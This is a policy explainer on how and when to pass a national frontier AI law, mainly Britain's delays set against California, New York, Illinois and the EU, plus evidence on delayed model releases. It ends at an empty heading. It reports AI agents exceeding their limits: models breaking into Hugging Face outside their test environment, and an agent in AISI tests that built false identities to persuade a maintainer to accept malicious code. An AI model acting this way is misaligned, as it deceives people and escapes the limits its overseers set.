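# Designing and Timing a National Frontier AI Law When Other Jurisdictions Are Moving

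## What frontier AI laws are and where they exist

A frontier AI law is a statute that puts duties on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT. It typically requires a company to publish how it guards against severe harm and to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Union has had such a law since 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own. Neither the US Congress nor the United Kingdom has passed one. The same companies offer their models almost everywhere, so a government drafting a law today has to decide how closely to match the duties they already have elsewhere.

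### The basic terms

American states now use definitions from California's SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The bill defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output, and can be adapted to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, and the heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these definitions almost word for word. The EU instead uses the term "general-purpose AI models", classes some of them as having "systemic risk", and sets a lower compute threshold.

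One such arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The legal figure is the total number of operations used in training, including later fine-tuning, though people often confuse it with a rate per second. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while 100,000 such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days. Legislators use the total as a stand-in for capability because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training, when nobody can yet measure how dangerous the model will be.

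The state laws target "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover biased hiring software or misleading chatbots. The EU's concept of systemic risk is wider and includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

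A safety framework is a company's written account of how it looks for such risks, how it responds to them, and how it keeps the model secure. The company decides in advance which capabilities would concern it, such as the ability to guide a novice towards a biological weapon, then tests for them and applies safeguards based on the results. The state laws leave most of the framework's content to the company, but require it to have a framework, publish it and follow it.

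Preemption means that a higher level of government takes away a lower level's power to regulate a subject. For example, Illinois's new law bars the state's cities from regulating frontier models. In American debate, the word usually refers to a federal law that would displace state laws. Such a law could be a "ceiling", which forbids stricter state rules, or a "floor", which permits them.

### Why a law would address the model and not its use

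Most AI rules govern how people use it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a shop to put up a notice if its cameras read customers' expressions to target advertisements (Gao Ya 高雅, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The duty falls on the shop, which chose to use the software this way, and the regulator needs to know little about how anyone built it.

That approach fails for a model with no particular use. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a general-purpose model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. No list of regulated uses would have covered it, because the danger lay in what the model could do for anyone with access. Some harms can also arise before a model has any customers. Thieves might steal its weights (the numbers adjusted in training, which in effect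 are the model), or the developer might lose control of it while staff are still using it internally. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights and manage the risks of internal use, since only the developer can provide that information.

One statute can contain both kinds of rule and put them on different timetables. The EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, as Gao reported. The duties on model builders stayed on schedule. While the delay was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that it would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over those companies. A drafter elsewhere therefore can't infer from a headline about Europe "delaying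 its AI law" that the rules for frontier models have been delayed.

### From promises to statutes

Companies promised much of this before any legislature required it. In May 2024, around an international summit in Seoul, 20 leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, assess and reduce the risks of their models, and protect the models from unauthorised access. The commitments do not cover whistleblowers, and no authority can enforce them. The Washington think tank CSIS compared the commitments with eight other frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It attributes their light requirements to negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

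The record since then is poor. CSIS cites a public tracker that grades the signatories on their promises. Anthropic earned a B–, and the other leading developers a C or worse. A campaigning group's grades are weak evidence, but California's legislators reached a similar view. They credited the major developers with making frameworks an industry practice, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", so they made the reporting mandatory. New York's legislators adopted nearly the same finding.

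More ambitious bills did not become law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on operators of computing clusters. CSIS concludes that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what industry was already doing. Existing laws have similar requirements, but the regulated companies had largely accepted that level of regulation beforehand, so the similarity is somewhat weaker evidence of the laws' quality.

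### The position in December 2026

- *European Union.* Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as the European Commission sets out in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.
- *California.* Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, which made it the first US state statute specifically on frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*; it has been in force since January 2026.
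- *New York.* Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley noted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- *Illinois.* Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.
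- *US Congress.* Members have introduced several bills, and Congress has passed none of them.
- *United Kingdom.* After long delays there is still no frontier statute, and the AI Security Institute tests models by voluntary agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a G20 accord in 2027, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

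As of late 2026, there is very little experience to show whether these laws work or do damage. Two of the four have not yet begun to apply, and California's is less than a year old. In Europe, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests only on 24 August 2026. Until then the office had relied on talks with developers about their practices, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and it still prefers to try those first. Most of the relevant companies have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can use to show that they meet the Act's duties.

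### Few builders, many legislatures

Very few companies can afford to build a frontier model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that California's SB 53 covers roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In May 2026, CSIS used public estimates of training computation and found only three models above the law's computation threshold, all from xAI and OpenAI. That method counts only models whose training computation outsiders have estimated, so the Brookings range is probably more accurate. The number of models will grow faster than the number of companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that analysts expect about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

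Every company named above is American or has an American parent. Their main rivals, such as DeepSeek, are Chinese. Most countries that might pass a frontier law therefore have no frontier developer, and their laws would apply to foreign companies.

Legislators have tied the duties to where a model is available, regardless of where its developer is based. RAISE covers any frontier model that a company builds, releases or runs wholly or partly in New York. Crowell & Moring observe that, read literally, the three state laws reach any major developer in the world. The EU also covers foreign companies that supply its market.

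However, legal reach does not guarantee that a regulator learns about incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, after acting outside their test environment. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A smaller country asking the same questions would have less leverage than the Commission, which has a continent-sized market behind it.

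### Four kinds of pressure to match or to wait

Governments in this position often hear that they should copy another jurisdiction's rules or wait for others to act first. People who give this advice may have any of four concerns in mind.

Trade and investment are one factor. A government that wants to attract American capital has to consider Washington's opposition to international AI regulation on innovation grounds. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, acknowledged this opposition in October 2026.

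Governments can also restrict access to the models themselves. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

Pressure can also come from a higher level of government. President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

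Differing rules also impose costs on companies. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

Lawyers disagree about how serious this last problem is. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois statute as an addition to an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats it as further evidence of a common state model. The second reading better fits the documents that companies must publish, because California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms. The laws differ in their deadlines, registration rules and audit requirements. These differences add some burden, but a company can meet all three deadlines by working to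 the shortest.

It helps to distinguish the four because they have different remedies. An equivalence clause, which lets a developer satisfy one law by complying with another, lowers the cost of complying with differing rules but does not placate a hostile trading partner. Federal preemption can override Illinois law but not British law. The warning about access is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave, so a drafter can check it against what they have done so far.

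### The decisions a drafter faces

Some choices constrain later ones. It makes little sense to argue over audits, for instance, before settling whom the law covers. A workable order is this:

1. Whether to legislate now or wait for other jurisdictions.
2. How much weight to give the claim that a law will cost the country access to models.
3. Which developers, models and harms to cover.
4. What to require by way of safety frameworks, risk assessments and published reports.
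5. Which incidents developers must report, how quickly, and how to protect employees who raise the alarm.
6. Whether to add independent audits, government testing or a power to stop a model.
7. How closely to match another jurisdiction's law, and whether to accept compliance with that law in place of one's own.
8. What a national law should do to the laws of states or regions beneath it.
9. When each duty should start, and who may update the law as the technology changes.

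## Deciding whether to legislate now or wait

Britain has the fullest record of this decision. For more than two years, its governments have promised, postponed and redesigned a frontier AI law, and ministers now say that an international agreement should come first. Two parliamentary committees disagree and have asked for legislation. Their arguments apply to most other countries because they, like Britain, rely on models that foreign companies control. Even Google DeepMind, based in London, has an American parent company.

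### Britain's bill, 2024 to 2026

The plan for a law grew out of a voluntary promise that companies only partly kept. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the government's new AI Safety Institute had been unable to access some of those models. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

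Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto promising binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's legislative programme, repeated the aim but didn't list a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a law would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers. At this stage ministers had a short, narrow bill in mind.

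In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration, and that they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That month Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). By June 2025 Kyle preferred a "comprehensive" bill in a later session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety. This tied the frontier rules to a bitter dispute between AI companies and artists over training data. Keir Starmer's government introduced neither the delayed bill nor the comprehensive one.

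Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026 and broke up the department that had been working on AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the AI brief went to the Cabinet Office and cyber security to the culture department, and that one think-tank head warned the split could stall the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill then before Parliament. Parliamentarians were already complaining that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). In August, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that the government was weighing a legal requirement for tests before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, kept that option open in a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, writing that the government was keeping "the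 full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

In October the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill that would give it powers over AI developers. But on 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

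Ministers have given a new main reason for delay at almost every stage: relations with Washington, the wish for a broader bill, the need for an international agreement, and access to models. These reasons are compatible, and each may have been sincere. But no minister said what condition would end the delay, and the government still has no timetable for a bill.

### The arguments for waiting

Reynolds's broadest argument is that no country can regulate the whole AI field alone. He said in an interview that it is "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go ..." (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He sees much of the AI race as a contest between the United States and China. He also thinks a country that proposes rules but has no companies to regulate is as badly placed as one that has all the companies and no rules (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary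 rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

How far this is true depends on what the law is for. A British law can't stop an American or Chinese lab from training a dangerous model, and the damage could still reach Britain. If the aim is to slow development worldwide, Reynolds is right that Britain needs other governments. But a British law can require a company that sells in Britain to report incidents there, publish its safety framework and submit its product to inspection. The EU and California already impose some of these duties on companies based elsewhere, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. Byrne made roughly this reply when he said that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His reply is weaker for open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese developers, because anyone can download and run them and there may be no seller in Britain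 to hold responsible.

The second argument concerns access. Reynolds told the BBC that the difficulty would arise if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". That would affect security as well as business. Narayan (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments. A country cut off from the newest models would have to defend itself with older tools, while attackers might still have the newest ones. But Reynolds was making a prediction, and the available evidence on delayed releases comes from a period when Britain had no frontier law.

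Officials also worry, as Constantin noted, that a new regulator could mean AISI loses its early access to American models. This narrower fear is easier to take seriously. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, and its results depend on seeing models early. It recently found, for example, that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. A developer would lose paying customers if it withdrew its product from Britain, but not if it stopped sending unreleased models to AISI, so a much smaller grievance could be enough for it to withhold them. It might also hesitate to show a model to researchers whose findings could lead to a fine.

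A drafter can reduce but not eliminate this risk by giving testing and enforcement to different bodies and limiting what the testers may pass on. A duty tied to sale in Britain applies most naturally once a company is ready to sell, but AISI wants access weeks earlier, when the model may exist only on servers in the United States.

Economic growth is another consideration. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one speaker said that Britain "fears impeding growth" and points to Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker accepted that regulation had damaged innovation in Europe but argued that regulation and growth were compatible, and asked why the government had hesitated over AI safety when it was willing to legislate on cyber security.

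The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) uses economic growth as an argument for a law. It cites OECD estimates that AI could raise Britain's labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The committee puts the upper end at £38 billion of extra output annually. It argues that people and businesses won't adopt AI widely enough to get these gains unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It also says testing and assurance could become an export industry.

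These figures estimate what AI might be worth to Britain, but neither side has estimated how much investment a frontier law would drive away or how much trust it would create. A law confined to frontier developers would directly burden only a handful of foreign-owned companies, so the fear about growth must rest mainly on how those companies would react. That fear is a stronger argument against a broad law covering everyone who uses AI.

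Another reason to wait is that the science is unsettled. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. That is a good reason to keep detailed technical standards out of a statute, but not to delay incident reporting, which is one way a government would learn the answers.

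### The arguments for acting

Supporters of a law argue first that voluntary cooperation is weak. According to the committee, it doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about safety. AISI had already had problems getting pre-release access by 2024. In October, Narayan said the government had spent "the last few weeks" working with the companies and the US government to keep access, which suggests that it remains uncertain. Those efforts succeeded, and AISI was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the need for them shows that Britain can lose access without passing any law, and that the companies may not be the only ones who decide.

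Byrne raised a related problem with Burnham on 30 November. According to the transcript he published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can have good reasons for redaction, including security, but a government cannot check those reasons without a legal right to the full version.

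The second argument is that incidents are already happening. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 cyber tests on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, eWeek reported, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false online identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

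This evidence partly supports both sides. About 8% of the runs went beyond their limits, which is serious even though some of the tests used reduced safeguards. But AISI discovered this under the voluntary system, so that system also produced useful knowledge. The July break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence for a reporting duty, because European officials learned of it from OpenAI's blog.

Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also read out a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing that its uncertainty was high. The attack figures are a weaker argument for a frontier law than they first appear, because criminals would ignore the law's duties and better defences might do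 more to stop them. A law would help mainly by making developers find and restrict dangerous hacking abilities before release.

Finally, a domestic law could affect Britain's standing in negotiations. A government that asks others to require incident reports and independent checks is in an awkward position if it requires neither at home. California, New York, Illinois and the EU can all bring working legal texts to a discussion. Britain does have a real asset in AISI, whose expertise the government has offered to share with other countries, and it hosted the Bletchley summit without a law of its own. A domestic statute would probably help more with negotiating details, such as what counts as an incident, than with getting other leaders to attend summits.

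### What the two committees want

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, is the closest thing Britain has to a specification for a frontier AI law. It comes from a committee on which Labour, the governing party, holds seven of the eleven seats. The table compares the ten gaps the report identifies in Britain's arrangements with California's SB 53, the most obvious model to copy.

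| Gap in British law | Nearest provision in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Defines catastrophic risk; companies set their own thresholds |
| Statutory power of access to models | None |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Companies describe their use of outside assessors; no duty to hire one |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Large developers explain how they manage risks from internal use |
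| Safety evidence before release | Transparency report with each new model |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Reports within 15 days, sooner if lives are in imminent danger |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | None |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, as with open weights | None specific to it |
| Liability and redress | Fines payable to the state; no compensation for victims |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on severe risks |

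A British copy of SB 53 would therefore at least partly fill about half of the gaps. It would not give the government access to models, require outside checks, create a power to halt deployment or set special rules for open weights. The first three of these would also be the most likely to provoke the companies whose cooperation ministers are trying to keep.

The committee doesn't think a list of targeted rules is enough. It suggests that Britain may also need a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The argument for combining them is that each has limits on its own. But drafting the whole programme could take a government years, and Kyle's comprehensive bill never reached Parliament.

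The other committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants a different law. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It draws on ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Its examples of harm include sexualised deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause. Most of these harms come from particular uses of AI, and many of the systems involved are much less capable than frontier models.

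The two inquiries agree on one point about responsibility for harm. The human rights committee found that powerful developers can pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their systems, which are often less able to spot a problem. It wants whoever is best placed to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. For a hazard built into a general-purpose model, that will usually be the developer.

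The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators. This is a reasonable answer for recruitment software, since Britain already has equality and data protection laws and bodies that enforce them. It doesn't answer Byrne's committee, because no existing British regulator has a general right to examine a frontier model before release, and AISI, which has the skills, is not a regulator. Putting both sets of demands in one bill makes it easy for ministers to answer the harder set with a reply that fits only the easier one. Separate bills would avoid that, and the frontier bill could be much shorter.

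### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's alternative is an agreement among the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He calls it the Manchester Compact and hopes to conclude it at the group's summit in November 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
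- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

A serious G20 agreement would address Reynolds's complaint about reach in a way no national law can, because the G20 includes both the United States and China. If every large market imposed the same duties, a developer would have little to gain by withholding a model from any one of them. Burnham also said people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed, which makes some agreement more plausible than it would have been a year earlier.

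The Compact faces considerable obstacles because the G20 works by consensus, its declarations don't bind members in law, and Washington has opposed international AI regulation. In a September 2026 statement, G20 ministers stressed national sovereignty, which suggests that members will accept shared principles more readily than shared obligations. If so, the Compact would still need national laws to give it force, and Britain, if it waited, would reach the end of 2027 without having written its own. The emphasis on sovereignty also leaves each member free to legislate for itself, so it gives Britain no reason to wait.

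The timetable adds to the problem. New York's legislature passed its frontier law in June 2025, and the duties begin in January 2027, about a year and a half later. If a British bill were introduced just after the November 2027 summit and took as long, it would take effect in mid-2029, around the time of the next general election, which must be held by August of that year. AISI warned in its letter that companies are already using AI to build their next models, and Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to begin introducing safeguards before the summit.

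An early law would probably need little change to fit the Compact. Two of the four guardrails, openness about risks and independent checks, already appear in some form in existing statutes, and the other two are too general to conflict with anything a drafter is likely to write. The case for waiting would be stronger if the talks were likely to settle the contents of the law, because a country that legislated early might then have to start again. Byrne's committee recommends domestic measures and has also called for evidence on a global convention in 2027.

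### Testing powers through a cyber security bill

While ministers argued against an AI law, they were seeking some of its powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. In his October statement, Narayan said the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI cyber risks and loss of control over AI systems, including through reports of near misses.

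The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives the official purpose as understanding how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations and consultation with industry. Smith (2026), a critic, writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the same clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse.

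The power works through the supply chain. If an electricity company uses an AI model in its operations, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier to an essential service, and the bill would then cover the developer even if it had no office in Britain. Smith argues that the same could happen to the developer of an open-weight model if someone else had built a product on it.

The two descriptions are compatible. Ministers may intend to make only narrow use of a power they have drafted broadly, and the regulations would set which companies it covers and what they must do. A reserve power also lets the government require tests in future without requiring any now, which helps to reconcile the clause with Reynolds's later rejection of compulsory testing. Companies may not find that distinction reassuring, and if the prospect of a testing law puts access at risk, the amendment already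 creates some of that risk.

Smith's complaint about procedure is persuasive. The government introduced the clause at the last stage at which Parliament could make substantial changes, and Smith expected 26 October to be the only real opportunity to examine it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed a more explicit alternative, which the UK Parliament list of amendments calls "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". His clause would have put the choice openly before Parliament, but it would also have made AISI an enforcer, which is close to what officials fear.

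On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office was still promising to pass the bill and to table a further amendment on whether the rules should cover government services. The AI clause's natural scope is the security of essential services, so even if it becomes law, it will not be a substitute for a frontier statute. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon, or that escaped its developer's control during training, might have no connection with a British power station or hospital. Burnham acknowledged that the bill doesn't fully address the wider problems of AI.

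This method is faster for other governments because a bill already in progress needs no new place in the legislative timetable. But it produces a vague power that receives little scrutiny and has a scope designed for another subject. It makes most sense as a stopgap with an expiry date.

### Canada, Australia and Japan

Other countries have faced the same choice, and three of them ended up with little or no binding law by different routes.

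Canada tried to act early, introducing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the meaning of that term largely to later regulations, and critics objected that Parliament could not tell whom it was regulating. The bill was still in committee when it lapsed at the end of Parliament's session on 6 January 2025. Evan Solomon, appointed minister for AI that May, said Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. This history suggests that waiting for a complete package carries its own risk, because a dispute over any part can stop the rest from passing.

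Australia dropped its plan for separate mandatory AI rules at the consultation stage. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight, and suggested applying them to general-purpose models as well. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose instead to rely on existing laws and regulators, and promised an AI safety institute to advise them. This approach resembles the British government's reply to its human rights committee. It has the same weakness for frontier models, because a consumer regulator that can act on a misleading chatbot still has no obvious way to learn what an unreleased model can do.

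Japan's parliament passed an act on the promotion of AI in May 2025 that carries no penalties. The act came fully into force that September and created a national headquarters for AI policy, led by the prime minister. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and the state may investigate harmful cases and issue guidance, but it can't fine a company under the act for refusing to cooperate. South Korea chose a middle course, passing a law with penalties that the government will impose only after a grace period.

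Of the three, the Japanese approach is the most useful to a government that fears losing access. It gives officials a legal basis for asking questions and gives companies little reason to leave. It probably would not work on a foreign developer in a dispute, because a company with few staff and little reputation at stake in the country could decline to answer. Most of its value may come from the institutions it creates, which a later law could give real powers.

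### Dividing the law between now and later

The arguments for waiting apply much more strongly to some parts of the law than to others, though much of the British debate treats it as a single package to pass or reject. The largest developers already publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents under other laws. It is very unlikely that one of them would withdraw from Britain to avoid sending the government a report that it must already send to California. These duties, along with protection for whistleblowers, would also be valuable without a G20 agreement, so a government could legislate for them now.

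The threat to access is most credible for compulsory testing before release and a power to halt deployment, and an international agreement would help most with these. A drafter could leave them out or include them in the statute with a later start date. If ministers alone choose that date, the provisions may never take effect. In Britain, Parliament approved age checks for online pornography in the Digital Economy Act 2017, but the government abandoned them in 2019 without ever bringing them into force. A safer clause would bring the provisions into force on a fixed date, perhaps six months after the November 2027 summit, unless Parliament votes to postpone them. The government could still negotiate first, but it would have to defend any further delay in public.

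## Testing the claim that a law costs access to models

Companies have launched models at different times in different countries for years, and researchers have compared the dates. Their work partly tests Reynolds's warning about losing access. It provides more evidence about data protection law than about the EU's AI Act, and no direct evidence about a frontier law in a country of Britain's size, because no such country has one.

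### What 375 releases show

Complaints that regulation delays access to AI models predate frontier AI laws. In January 2025, an article in Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was not yet available in the EU or Britain. It listed Sora with Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features as launches that European rules had delayed. OpenAI released Sora in both markets at the end of February. Lists like this leave out launches that happened on time, so they can't show how common delays are.

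*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and Britain at the same time as the US, later or never. For each late or missing release, they used public sources to judge the most likely main cause.

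In the study, 11% of the releases (about 41) came late or not at all in the EU, and 7% (about 26) in Britain. Those add up to about 67, nearly the same as the 68 cases in the dataset, so the study appears to count each market separately. A model that was late or missing in both would then count twice, and the number of different models affected could be as low as about 41.

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, poor language support or an unfinished product, and three are unexplained. The 375 releases in two markets gave companies 750 opportunities to hold something back, and they did so mainly because of regulation in about 7.5% of them.

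The regulatory delays came mostly from data protection law, especially its application to training on personal data. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for using information about identifiable people, and training data drawn from much of the public internet inevitably includes a great deal of it. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

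Britain makes a useful comparison because it kept broadly the same data protection law after leaving the EU and has no AI Act. Companies still held back 7% of releases there, so delays can happen without a frontier law. GovAI attributes the EU's higher figure to more aggressive enforcement and to regulators who took longer to clarify how the law applied to language models. If that is right, uncertainty about what a rule requires can delay a launch as much as the rule itself. A legislature can reduce that uncertainty by having the regulator publish guidance well before the duties begin.

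The attribution of causes is the least certain part of the study. Companies rarely publish their reasons for a launch date, and they have an incentive to blame regulation, because doing so sounds better than admitting a shortage of chips and puts pressure on legislators. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, notes that technology companies increasingly cite EU rules when they hold products back. Some of the 56 cases may therefore have had causes other than regulation. The study could also understate the role of regulation, since a company with legal worries may not disclose them. GovAI calls its attributions tentative and says that regulation was not necessarily the only cause.

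The study also leaves out Apple and Microsoft, which are part of the public complaint, so it can't settle whether European law delayed their products. Some of the disputes over those products concern the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, which a frontier AI law would not resemble.

### How much the delays mattered

The 11% counts each late model once, whether it is a research model from 2019 that few people would have missed or a flagship from 2026. To judge how much the delays mattered, GovAI looked at which model ranked highest at each moment on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model, and the EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was unavailable there as a web app.

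Even then, European businesses could build on Claude 3 Opus through its API, the connection that lets other software use a model, from the same day as American ones. The delay affected people who wanted to use Anthropic's own app. For a government worried about productivity, API access matters more than the headline percentage, because much commercial use of AI happens through other companies' software.

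Meta held back about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain, the highest rates of the four companies. The combined rate for the other three in the EU must therefore be below 11%. Before using the average, a drafter should ask which companies the country depends on.

Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had become more commercial, with experienced compliance teams and more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators had clarified the data protection rules. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models already applied then, so the lack of delays is weak evidence that the duties themselves don't keep models out, although the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for breaching them.

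This evidence weakens the security argument for caution less than the economic one. GovAI found no delays in public releases, but in the same months companies offered some specialised or especially capable models, including GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, only to organisations they had selected. A ministry that wants to find flaws in its own software may care more about those models than about any chatbot. Its access depends on whether a company selects it as a partner, and release dates are little help in predicting how a new law would affect that choice.

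### Europe since August 2026

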